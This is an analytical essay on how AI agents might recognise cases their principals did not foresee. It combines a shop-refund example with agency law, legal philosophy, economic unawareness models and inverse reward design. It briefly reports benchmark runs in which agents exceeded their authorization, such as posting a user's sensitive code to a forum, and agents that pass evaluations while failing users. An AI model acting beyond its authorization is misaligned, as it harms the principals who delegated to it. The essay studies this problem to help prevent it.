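# Whether an AI agent can recognize a situation its principals did not foresee

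## Unforeseen by the principal and unfamiliar to the model

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, editing records, running programs or spending money. Most agents today are built around a large language model. An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. The term comes from the law of agency, which *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies to software. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship in which a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. An agent's authorization is what its principal allows it to do, whether through words, rules or settings.

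No authorization lists every case, so whoever writes one takes a good deal for granted about the cases they don't have in mind, often without noticing. Anything the principal takes to be true of the cases ahead is an operating assumption, and a situation in which an operating assumption is false is an unforeseen case. *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2025) explains that developers of agents cannot avoid assumptions either, because an agent might meet endlessly many situations and developers have limited money and training time. A company that builds a self-driving system for North America, for example, may reasonably train it only to drive on the right. Whether an agent can tell that it has met an unforeseen case depends on how the case compares with what the principal had in mind and how it compares with what the model met in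 training, two comparisons that are easy to confuse.

### A refund limit and a recalled kettle

Suppose the owner of an online shop has an agent handle customer messages. Her one rule is that it should refund faulty goods, up to $200 per order, without asking her. She is thinking of chipped mugs and dead lamps. She assumes that complaints are unrelated, so one bad decision can cost her at most $200, and that the shop should pay when goods are faulty. Then a manufacturer recalls a kettle, of which the shop has sold 800, and offers to repay the buyers itself. The buyers write to the shop, each honestly asking for a $60 refund that the rule allows. An agent that pays them all spends $48,000 of the shop's money on refunds the manufacturer had offered to cover.

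The same rule was sound for the same agent the day before. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's authority can become inappropriate during a task even if the agent itself does not change.

The principal did not foresee the recall, but the messages about it are ordinary. An input is unfamiliar when it is unlike the model's training data, whether or not the principal foresaw it. The refund agent could receive inputs that are unforeseen, unfamiliar, both, or neither.

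| | Familiar to the model | Unfamiliar to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen by the owner** | A chipped mug, $18, with a photograph. | A return slip in the warehouse's own fault codes. The owner's rule covers each code; no training text contains them. |
| **Unforeseen by the owner** | Buyers of the recalled kettle ask for their $60. | A customer's purchasing software, using a data format that came out last week, asks to undo thirty orders it placed by mistake. |

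A detector of unusual inputs could screen what reaches the agent. Engineers have built many, some for out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that come from a different source than the training data, and some for open-set recognition, in which a classifier rejects objects that belong to none of its known categories. The detector should flag the message from the purchasing software and let the chipped mug through. But it would also let the kettle through, because a complaint about a faulty kettle looks like other complaints about faulty kettles, and it would flag the slip with the fault codes, which the owner had planned for. Even a detector that measured unfamiliarity perfectly would make both mistakes every time.

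The agent can still recognize the kettle case as one the owner didn't foresee. A model that has read about many recalls may know that claims arrive in bulk and that the manufacturer often pays. This knowledge helps if the agent compares it with what the owner could have meant by $200. Scoring how odd a message looks doesn't include that comparison.

Wray and colleagues come closer to the owner's problem than most, since they define an agent's design scope by the explicit or implicit assumptions behind it. But the out-of-scope situations they list all involve something the agent lacks. A car trained at ordinary speeds has no policy for driving far above 100 mph. A lane-following system trained without snow has no features that suit a snowy road, and a vehicle near a volcano may be unable to tell lava from rock. On the morning of the recall, the refund agent has a rule that applies and a message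 it can read, and it may even have the recall notice. The problem is that its owner did not foresee the recall.

### Breaches, unclear wording and failed assumptions

Studies of agents and their permissions often measure different problems that resemble the kettle case. If the agent refunds $240 for a lamp, it breaches a stated limit, and a few lines of code could have blocked the payment. If the owner writes "refund the customer's last order" and the customer placed two orders in the same minute, the wording is unclear, and the agent could settle it by asking. In the kettle case, the wording is clear and the agent stays within it. Legal philosophers call this problem the open texture of rules.

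Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents exceed their authorization. They collected 44 documented incidents in which an agent went beyond what its principal had asked, and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completion and a list of actions outside the authorization. In one, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a compilation error and to consult a forum, and the agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The researchers tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of the runs, the agent performed a listed action. The rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high (19.1%).

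Those numbers are sobering, but somebody had to know of an action to list it, so the 19.2% does not measure how agents fare in cases that nobody imagined. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their metric misses actions off the list. The border is also less sharp than my example of the $240 lamp suggests, at least because the instruction about the forum did not explicitly ban posting. One could describe that user as having an unstated limit or an unstated assumption, and I doubt the choice matters much. The clear cases are those where even a careful reader would find nothing in the instruction against the action.

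Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, a conceptual paper from a software company, separate unclear meaning from missing authority. Their example is close to the refund limit: a travel agent program may rebook an employee's flight alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. If the meeting time is missing, it asks. If the fare rises further, it escalates. They call the set of actions open to the agent its delegation envelope and define it as

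D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

where A holds the available actions and the four conditions require that an action fit the meaning of the task, rest on admissible evidence, follow a permitted method and fall under the agent's institutional authority. A kettle refund can pass all four. Armesto and Kolb are careful to add that "authorized" means authorized under the operative policy, which may itself be incomplete. They also suggest observable signs that an authorization needs more work, such as frequent clarifying questions, conflicting citations, repeated retries and denied permissions. The recall need not produce any of them.

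An evaluation that checked each refund against the rule would mark all 800 correct. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent satisfies a system's evaluations and still fails the user who delegated the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. The shop owner's case needs a further distinction, because she did ask for what the agent did but would not have if she had thought of recalls.

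### What a case is novel relative to

*Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) proposes a definition of novelty meant to serve every branch of AI. It distinguishes the world, the agent's observation of the world, and the agent's interpretation of that observation. At time t the world is in a state w_t. A perceptual operator P, which covers the sensors and any processing outside the agent, turns that state into an observation x_t = P(w_t), which is the agent's only access to the world. A recognition function f_t takes the observation and the agent's current internal state, and returns a new internal state s_t and an action a_t. The set N contains the internal states in which the agent judges the world to be novel.

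Outside the agent there is a record of every world state it has experienced, E_t = {w_1, …, w_t}. This is not the agent's memory, and the agent may have kept none of it. A function D_w measures how dissimilar two world states are for the task at hand, and a threshold δ_w fixes how much dissimilarity matters. A world state w′ is a world novelty when even its nearest neighbour in the record is too far away:

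min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w, taken over all w in E_{t−1}

The record stops at t−1 because one that included the present would always contain a perfect match. Observation novelty is defined the same way, except that its function D_o compares states only as they appear through P. Agent novelty is the agent's own judgment, made when it cannot match an observation to any state it knows or when it assigns the observation to N. A situation can be novel in one of these senses but not another. Boult and colleagues call a world novelty imperceptible if it does not make the observation novel, and they call a novelty ignored if the world or the observation is novel but the agent does not register it.

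They separately measure regret, which is the loss from the action the agent took minus the loss from the best action, ℓ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a*). Their test case, CartPole, is a simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. When they gave a near-optimal program a wrong value for the strength of its own push, its predictions became less accurate and dissimilarity rose. The pole still stayed up just as well over a reasonable range of wrong values, so a real difference doesn't always affect performance. A sideways force on the cart did hurt performance, and stronger forces hurt it more.

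The shop needs one substitution in this scheme. Boult and colleagues do not make it, and what follows is an inference from their definitions rather than a result of theirs. Replace E_{t−1}, the states the agent has met, with C, the cases the owner considered when she wrote her rule. A case w′ is then unforeseen when

min D(c, w′) > δ, taken over all c in C

Novelty relative to experience wears off with repetition. The first kettle request is new to the shop's records, but the fiftieth has 49 near-identical neighbours, so its minimum distance from past requests is almost zero. The owner has still never thought about recalls, and C grows only when she thinks of new situations. An agent that learned from its own record would therefore treat the kettle refunds as increasingly routine as the damage mounted. The fault codes are the opposite case, because the first slip is new to the records but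 was in C from the start.

An auditor with good logs could rebuild most of E_t, but nobody can rebuild C, which is in the owner's head and which even she could not write out in full. The agent has only traces of it in her wording, the sum she chose, and the kind of shop she runs. Inverse reward design, a method that uses the objective a designer wrote down to infer what the designer wanted, does not recover C because it takes the setting the designer had in mind as given. Experimenters avoid the difficulty by playing the principal and deciding in advance which assumption will fail.

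More also depends on the choice of the dissimilarity function D. Nobody considered a green mug bought on a leap day, and nobody needed to, because none of the owner's assumptions depends on the colour or the date. The kettle messages are close to the chipped mug if D compares wording, but far from it if D compares how many other claims share the same cause or who ought to pay. D must follow the owner's assumptions, so it is simpler to define an unforeseen case directly as one in which an assumption is false.

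Boult and colleagues define novelty relative to an agent, and so do Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) in *NovelGym*, a simulated grid world for testing agents. Goel and colleagues call an aspect of the world novel for an agent if the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it knows. The height of a lamp is novel for a robot vacuum cleaner, though irrelevant to cleaning. They define only transformations, such as a new layout, a new object or a changed cost, in terms of the environment; whether a transformation is a novelty depends on the agent that encounters it. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, object that under agent-relative definitions nobody can compare two agents on the same novelty unless the agents have identical histories. They define novelty as the difference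 between two environments, regardless of time or any agent's experience.

Neither definition settles whether the kettle recall was unforeseen. Two shops could have the same software, order history and customers, while only one owner's rule ends with "send recalls to me". The environment changes identically in both shops, and the agents have had identical experience, but the recall is unforeseen only in the shop whose rule doesn't mention recalls.

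### Three steps and two errors

To recognize an unforeseen case, an agent must notice a sign of it, conclude that an operating assumption has failed, and change its behavior as a result.

Older schemes for novelty divide the work differently. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) has the agent detect a novelty, characterize it and accommodate it. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) gives the example of an underwater vehicle, built for shallow coastal water, that strays towards a volcanic vent. The vehicle should monitor for anomalies, diagnose their cause and repair its own expertise. In Langley's account, an agent monitors by comparing observations with its expectations, but the refund agent expects complaints and gets them. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) goes further by requiring that a novelty bring the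 agent's plan to an impasse. No plan fails on the morning of the recall, since every refund goes through.

These schemes are also meant to produce an agent that adapts and carries on. Recognition requires less, since a pause, a refusal or a question to the owner would each count as a change in what the agent does, whether or not it was the right change.

The refund agent can fail at any of the steps. It may see one message at a time, with no view of the queue and no mention of a recall, which makes the novelty imperceptible in Boult and colleagues' sense. It may read the recall notice and correctly take it as proof that the kettle is faulty, but nothing more. Or it may write in its working notes that this looks like a recall and that the manufacturer should probably pay, and then issue the refund anyway. Boult and colleagues would count the novelty as identified in the third case, because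 the agent reached the right internal state, but the owner would see no difference between the three failures.

An agent can miss an unforeseen case by treating it as routine, or raise a false alarm by treating a routine case as unforeseen. It can avoid all misses by asking about everything, or all false alarms by asking about nothing, so judging it requires both error rates. When unforeseen cases are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most flags are false alarms. Suppose ten unforeseen cases turn up among 1,000 routine ones, and the agent flags nine of the ten along with 5% of the routine ones. The owner then reads 59 flagged messages to find the nine that needed her attention, and still bears the consequences of the one the agent missed.

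## How law, philosophy and economics treat cases a rule-maker did not foresee

Counting an agent's misses and false alarms requires identifying the cases its principal failed to foresee, but nobody can list all the cases she did foresee. Lawgivers, judges and parties to contracts have faced the same problem for centuries. Their answers vary, but most rely on what the rule-maker was trying to do instead of a list of foreseen cases.

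### What the lawgiver would have said

Aristotle gives the oldest of these answers in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, he argues, and on some matters no general statement is quite correct. The lawgiver therefore writes down what holds for most cases, knowing that it will fail in others. When an exception arises, it is right to correct the rule as the lawgiver would if he were present, and as he would have written it if he had thought of the case. Aristotle calls this correction equity and compares it to the lead ruler used in Lesbian masonry, which bends to the shape of each stone.

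Another translation, *Justice*, has "if he had known" in place of "if the case had occurred to him". The difference matters for the shop, because the owner surely knew that manufacturers recall products but didn't think of it when she wrote the refund rule.

On either reading, Aristotle's question adds to what the rule-maker knows without changing what she wants. If the owner saw the queue, the 800 kettles and the manufacturer's offer, she would presumably send the buyers to the manufacturer. Nobody needs to know which cases she had considered. But Aristotle describes how a judge should handle an exception already before him. To find the exceptions, an agent would have to ask his question about every refund and compare the answer with what the rule requires, and its comparisons would be only as good as its understanding of the owner.

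### Vehicles in the park

The best-known modern discussion concerns an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a public park. H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, used it in a 1957 Harvard lecture and again in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. The rule plainly bans cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it bans roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty about the limits of general words "open texture."

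He argues that no drafter can remove it because of two handicaps. The first is ignorance of fact, since nobody can know all the combinations of circumstances that the future may bring. The second is indeterminacy of aim. People who ban vehicles from a park have decided that peace there is worth the exclusion of cars, but they have not weighed it against the pleasure of children with toy cars, because they never thought of toy cars. Whoever settles that case makes the aim more definite.

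Aristotle assumes the lawgiver would have had an answer to an unforeseen case, whereas Hart thinks there may be none until somebody chooses. Suppose the kettle manufacturer will take three months to pay and the buyers are getting angry. The owner may have no view on whether their goodwill is worth $48,000 until someone asks her. If so, an agent that predicted her answer would be making one up, though it could still recognize that she had not settled the question.

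"Faulty goods" covers a recalled kettle as plainly as "vehicle" covers a bus, so the kettle case is not a matter of open texture in this narrow sense. It is closer to what Hart criticizes in formalism, which picks a few features of the plain cases and applies the rule to anything that has them. He objects that this settles future cases "in the dark" and sweeps in some that the rule-makers would have wanted to leave out. But he also thinks people need some rules they can apply without asking an official each time, and that the right balance depends on the subject. Very few circumstances change anyone's view of killing, so a flat ban with a few exceptions works well, while a "fair rate" for an industry needs judgment case by case. The owner could sort her agent's permissions in the same way. A ban on publishing customers' home addresses would still be right in almost any situation she did not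 foresee, but who should pay for a faulty kettle depends on facts that a refund request leaves out.

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, argued that Hart had misdescribed even the plain cases. People readily apply a rule against vehicles in the park to a noisy car, he replied, because the car has to be kept out whether the rule is meant to protect quiet or the safety of people walking. But if local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal there as a memorial, the case is not easy, even though the truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition. Fuller also imagined a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who has nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. A judge who followed only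 the rule's wording would fine the passenger and release the man with the blanket.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Fuller as insisting that a rule's language alone could never determine any legal outcome. Fuller's examples don't establish that much, but they do show that someone who checks only the words will sometimes miss a case the rule doesn't fit. An agent that checks refunds only against the rule will miss such cases too. The examples also make these cases look easier to recognize than they are, because Fuller has already picked out the pedestal and the blanket for his readers, while an agent has to find the telling fact among many others.

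Fuller's account of the noisy car suggests a test, although he does not propose one. A case can be treated as routine if every plausible purpose of the rule leads to the same result. The owner may have written her rule to keep customers happy, to correct the shop's own mistakes, or to save herself time. For the $18 mug, all of these purposes favour a refund. For the kettles, saving time favours paying, but correcting the shop's own mistakes does not, because the manufacturer is at fault and has offered to pay. The agent can see this conflict without knowing which purpose the owner had.

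### Authority at the moment of acting

Courts have had to decide what human agents may do in situations their principals did not foresee, and the American Law Institute summarizes the results in its Restatements of the common law. Rasmusen (1995) notes in *The Economics of Agency Law and Contract Formation* that judges need not follow these. He quotes section 33 of the second Restatement, which allows an agent to do only what he can reasonably infer that the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated and on the facts "as he knows or should know them at the time he acts". An agent's authority can therefore shrink when the facts change, even if his instructions stay the same.

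The third Restatement, which replaced the second, keeps this timing. Under its section 2.02, reproduced in the law-school text *Agency* (Open Casebook, 2025), the agent reads the principal's words as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the circumstances of which the agent has notice. In one exercise there, Paul hires Adam to sign contracts for some rare gaming books. The seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from school, who slips in a clause that sends Paul's old bullying claims to arbitration. Adam has no authority to sign, even if Paul never mentioned arbitration clauses, because no reasonable person would think that an instruction to buy books covers giving up a trial over something unrelated.

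Section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) fits the kettle example best. Under it, an agent's authority ends when circumstances arise from which "the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". Because of the word "should", an agent who misses obvious signs loses authority just as one who notices them and carries on does.

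Section 47 of the first Restatement dealt separately with gaps in an agent's instructions. If an unforeseen situation arose that the authorization did not provide for, and the agent could not practicably reach the principal, he could do what he reasonably believed necessary to prevent substantial loss. Chief Justice Stearns (1934) applied the section in *De Pasquale v. Societa De M. S. Maria*, where the president of a Rhode Island beneficial society had sued four other officers in the society's name. A court order barred those officers from holding a meeting, so they hired a lawyer without holding one, and the society contested his $225 fee. Stearns found the gap by looking at what the usual limits would do to the society's interests, not by searching the by-laws for a missing clause. He reasoned that the society could not act for itself, that its officers had a duty to protect it, and that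 denying them a lawyer would frustrate its purpose.

The order blocked the officers' usual course, so they could hardly overlook the problem. Similarly, in 1849 the Supreme Court of Alabama approved the conduct of an agent who could not follow his instructions in an "unforeseen emergency". The refund agent meets no obstacle, its terms do cover the kettles, and it can message its owner, so section 47 would not help it. Courts also apply these tests after somebody has lost money and complained, when the decisive fact is already obvious. The tests set a standard for agents, but the cases don't show how often human agents meet it.

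### Unawareness

Economists usually meet the problem in contracts, where they use "unforeseen contingency" for an event the parties did not think of. The economist Oliver Hart gave an example from building his own home, when he failed to foresee that city regulations might rule out the driveway he had planned. He was unaware of the regulations rather than uncertain about them, because he did not know that he didn't know about them.

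Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether the usual mathematics of knowledge has room for this. It starts from a set Ω of possible states of the world. An event E is a set of states, such as all those in which the regulations forbid the driveway. K(E) is the set of states in which the person knows that E holds, U(E) is the set in which he is unaware of E, and ¬ stands for all the remaining states. They set out four conditions:

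- **Plausibility**, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)): someone unaware of E neither knows E nor knows that he doesn't know it.
- **KU introspection**, K(U(E)) = ∅: he never knows that he is unaware of that particular event.
- **AU introspection**, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)): he is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- **Necessitation**, K(Ω) = Ω: he always knows that some state in Ω is the true one.

Each looks harmless, but together they give

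U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

By AU introspection, a person who is unaware of an event E is also unaware of U(E), the event that he is unaware of E. By plausibility, he then does not know ¬K(U(E)), the event that he does not know U(E). But by KU introspection he never knows U(E), so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole state space Ω. By necessitation he always knows Ω, so there is no state in which he is unaware of anything. Roughly, in the model he understands the full list of possibilities, so he cannot be unaware of any of them.

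Other theorists dispute how widely this applies. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models may fail for only one of them. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) argues that anyone who is really unaware of something violates necessitation, so the case against the model cannot use necessitation as a premise. He proposes a revised condition that removes the contradiction.

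The theorem matters most for a planning program that works from a fixed list of states. Such a program can give a recall a low probability if recalls are on its list, but it cannot represent that something is missing from the list. The refund agent, by contrast, may know plenty about recalls even though its owner never thought of them. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) models several people using poorer and richer sets of states, so that one person can reason about what another has failed to consider. An agent that recognized the kettle case would be reasoning about its owner in this way.

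Dekel and colleagues find it plausible that someone could know there is something he is unaware of, but absurd that he could know which event it is. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) reviews models, beginning with those of the economist David Kreps, in which a person first chooses a menu of actions and later an action from it. An observer infers from her choice of menu which contingencies she allows for. Someone who pays to keep an option open without being able to say when she would use it behaves as if she expects surprises. Aristotle's lawgiver, who knows that his law will fail somewhere, also expects cases he cannot specify, and so does an owner who adds "ask me about anything odd" to her instructions. Her agent still has to work out what counts as odd.

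Another group of models covers what to believe after becoming aware of a new possibility. Under a principle called reverse Bayesianism, which *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) attributes to Karni and Vierø, the relative probabilities of the events a person had already considered stay fixed. If the owner thought the next complaint was twice as likely to be about a mug as a lamp, and she then thinks of recalls and gives them a 10% chance, mugs go from 67% to 60% and lamps from 33% to 30%. *Unforeseen Evidence* notes that becoming aware of a possibility is often informative in itself, which would change those ratios. Either way, the calculation starts after she has thought of recalls, so it cannot explain how she came to think of them.

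*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the economics of contracts to AI. A complete contingent contract would state what to do in every contingency, and *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) treats it as the ideal form of alignment between an AI system and human goals. Real contracts are usually incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions, the scores that designers give AI systems to maximize, are incomplete in a similar way. Law, custom and other structures outside the contract fill the gaps for people, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that can use these structures too. The refund agent could learn from custom that a manufacturer usually pays for its own recall, which the owner never wrote down, but it could learn only what owners typically want.

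### Three owners with the same rule

Aristotle's question, Fuller's purposes and the legal test of assent don't require a list of foreseen cases, but they do require knowledge of what the rule-maker believes. For example, two shops might have the same rule and the same 800 recalled kettles. The first owner never thought about recalls. The second has been through one and has decided to refund buyers at once and reclaim the money from the manufacturer. Both want loyal customers and low costs, so an agent that knew only their wording and their aims would have to treat them alike, and would be wrong about one of them. To tell them apart, it needs to know what each owner believes about recalls, which it could learn from an old email, from a line for reclaimed refunds in the accounts, or by asking.

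The third owner also never thought about recalls, but her manufacturer is bankrupt, and she would refund every buyer herself because she thinks she owes it to them. An agent that checked only whether she would still approve each refund would correctly predict that she would, and would issue them. But her assumption that complaints are unrelated has still failed, and she would have wanted to hear about it before the $48,000 left her account, if only to make sure she could cover that month's wages.

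## Formal models that infer which cases an instruction was written for

An agent that cannot ask its principal what she believes may still learn something from her instruction if it has some idea of the cases she had in mind when she gave it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this idea. The instruction in its model is a reward function, a formula that scores the agent's behavior. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to walk to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so her formula favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. If the robot then meets lava, which she did not anticipate, it may walk into it by following her formula literally.

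Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the formula Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it. They call her formula the proxy reward, and the one that would capture her wishes the true reward. On her lava-free map, adding a heavy penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's path, so the robot can't conclude from the missing penalty that she doesn't mind lava. They compare this to ordinary speech, where a listener who hears that some of the apples are red assumes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so, whereas Alice had no such reason to mention lava.

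### From the proxy reward to the true one

The model describes a path ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells. A reward function is a list of weights w, one per feature, and a path scores w·φ(ξ), the sum of its features times their weights. Alice's proxy weights are w̃, the weights she really wants are w\*, and M̃ is the environment she has in mind. She pictures a robot that mostly takes high-scoring paths, and π(ξ | w̃, M̃) is the probability she gives to each path. The model assumes that she tends to choose a proxy that leads to good behavior in M̃:

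P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*·φ(ξ)]), with ξ drawn from π(ξ | w̃, M̃)

The number β represents her skill at picking a proxy. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a high β she nearly always picks one of the best. This skill applies only to the environment she imagined.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some set of weights w is the true one:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃(w̃)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃(v)) dv

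P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the proxy. φ̃(v) is the average features of the paths that a robot with proxy v would take in M̃, and the integral runs over every proxy v that Alice could have written. Without Z(w), the robot would favour weights that give every path a high score, whether or not they explain her choice. But to compute Z(w), the robot has to solve a planning problem for each possible proxy, and there may be infinitely many.

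Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One samples a limited number of proxies and adds up their terms. The other treats the proxy's path as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and infers her wishes from those demonstrations with an existing method, inverse reinforcement learning.

### One lava cell and a detour

Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the robot considers two possible weights for lava, 0 and −10. No path on Alice's map crosses lava, so both weights give every path there the same score and explain her proxy equally well. The robot therefore keeps its initial odds, say even odds. It now has to choose between a straight path of five steps, one of them on lava, and a detour of nine steps.

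| Route | If lava costs nothing | If lava costs 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 5 steps | −5 | −15 | −10 | −15 |
| Detour, 9 steps | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

The literal robot goes straight, for a score of −5. A robot that averages over its two candidates takes the detour, and so does one that plans for the worst case. If the detour is lengthened to 12 steps, the averaging robot walks through the lava (−10 against −12), while the worst-case robot still goes around. Averaging amounts to planning as if lava certainly carried a penalty of 5, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject it because it discards the uncertainty that the inference found.

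The robot's inference depends on which map Alice had in mind. Suppose that map had lava in the same spot, and she still wrote a formula without a lava penalty. For simplicity, assume that β is 1, that the robot always takes the highest-scoring route, and that Alice can choose only between a proxy with the penalty and one without it. She would leave out the penalty about 98% of the time if lava were harmless, and about 0.25% of the time if its true penalty were 10. If the robot started with even odds on these two possibilities, it would now put the chance that she minds lava at about 1 in 400.

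The shop owners have the same refund rule, with no recall clause. That omission is likewise good evidence that an owner consents to applying the rule during a recall, but only if she had already been through a recall when she wrote the rule.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a set of small grid maps. The training map has no lava, but lava covers 5% of the cells in the test maps. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

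In two of the four conditions the robot gets clean labels for the terrain. In one, it has a separate indicator for each of grass, dirt, target and lava, and the lava indicator is never active in training. In the other, it has two sensors that always agree in training, but one classifies lava as grass and the other classifies it as the target. There, a literal robot can mistake lava for its destination, while the robot that uses the inference heads for a cell that both sensors identify as the target.

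The remaining two conditions are more realistic, because the designer built no indicator for lava. The robot receives 50 numbers for each cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain. The designer, who has forgotten that lava exists, wants to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, she fits a formula directly to the numbers from 1,000 samples of known terrain. In the other, she trains a classifier to sort cells into the three known types and assigns a reward to each type.

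With clean labels, the robots that used inverse reward design reliably avoided lava. They did much the same when the proxy worked on the raw numbers. Many formulas fit the three known terrains equally well but disagree about lava, so a cautious planner avoids it. With the classifier, every method did much worse. The classifier has to label each lava cell as grass, dirt or target, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as the target. In terms of the three steps of recognition, the classifier can discard the sign before the robot can draw any conclusion from it.

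The planning rule also mattered. The researchers sampled possible true rewards and had the robot plan for the worst of them. This worked better when the robot took the worst reward for each step rather than for the whole path, because a single sampled reward that penalized lava was then enough to keep it away. A worst-case planner also needs a zero point for its scores. If the zero point gives one option a score of 0 under every candidate reward, the planner chooses that option unless another scores above 0 under all of them. The best zero point in their tests was the robot's average behavior in training, so when the robot was uncertain, it leaned towards what it had done before. That suits a robot that can walk around lava, but it could lead a shop agent that usually gives refunds to favour paying for the kettles.

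Lavaland cannot measure false alarms because none of the new terrain was harmless, so a robot that avoided everything new would have had a perfect score. The researchers set the proxies themselves or drew them at random instead of having other people write them, and their model of Alice's mistakes leaves out systematic ones.

### Assumptions behind the inference

The robot receives M̃, the environment its designer imagined, as an input. In Lavaland that is the training map. The shop agent has no such map and must guess what its principal imagined. If it wrongly assumes that anyone who runs a shop must have thought of recalls, it will read the missing clause as consent. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets up an experiment on a similar mistake, in which the robot is wrong about the options a person was choosing from. For example, a simulated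 person might choose only among paths without diagonal moves while the robot assumes she could also move diagonally. The robot could then mistake a path she never considered for one she rejected.

The true reward must also be among the robot's candidates, or close to one of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. A weighted sum of colours is unlikely to match what anyone wants from a walking robot. The kettle case has the same problem if the agent's only features are an item's price and whether it is faulty. No weighting of these features can express "unless the manufacturer is paying", so all the candidates lead to the same decision on the 800 refunds, and planning for the worst of them makes no difference.

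If the features do include the manufacturer's offer, the agent will instead be too cautious, because it will be wary of anything absent from the imagined setting, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. The shop agent might hesitate over the first customer who sends a video instead of a photograph. A narrower prior would help, since an agent that already knew that owners don't care about file formats would have no reason to hesitate. But the model doesn't explain where that knowledge comes from.

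### Questions to the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask its designer follow-up questions. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) built a method for choosing those questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, Alice wants a program to buy plane tickets. She adjusts its reward function until it picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. Plain inverse reward design correctly leaves open whether she minds them, but has no way to settle the question. The new method has her choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. When she chooses the second, the program learns that she would pay more to avoid flying at night. The normalizing constant also takes little compute, because it sums over only the functions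 offered to her.

In simulations, a few such questions led to better choices in new environments than plain inverse reward design, which stayed too uncertain to generalize well. But the questions concern behavior in the training environment. They could reveal a preference about overnight flights, which were already available there, but no choice between routes on Alice's lava-free map could reveal her view of lava.

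One response is to collect instructions for more environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward function for each environment and treats each function as evidence of what the designer wants. On average this took 25.7% less time than writing one function for all the environments, and the result had 43.6% less regret. The method also records which environment each instruction was for. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) looks for failures before deployment by proposing environments where the current proxy would do badly. Robotics experts confirmed that the proposals were edge cases with undesirable behavior. However, the method can only draw from a given distribution of environments, so it will never propose a recall if that distribution contains none.

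*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) moves the questions to the environments the agent meets in use. The agent collects these environments in batches and asks the question it expects to be most informative. The person answers it separately for each environment, and the updated probabilities carry over to the next batch. Until the agent has learned enough, a risk-averse planner steers it towards actions whose reward is most certain.

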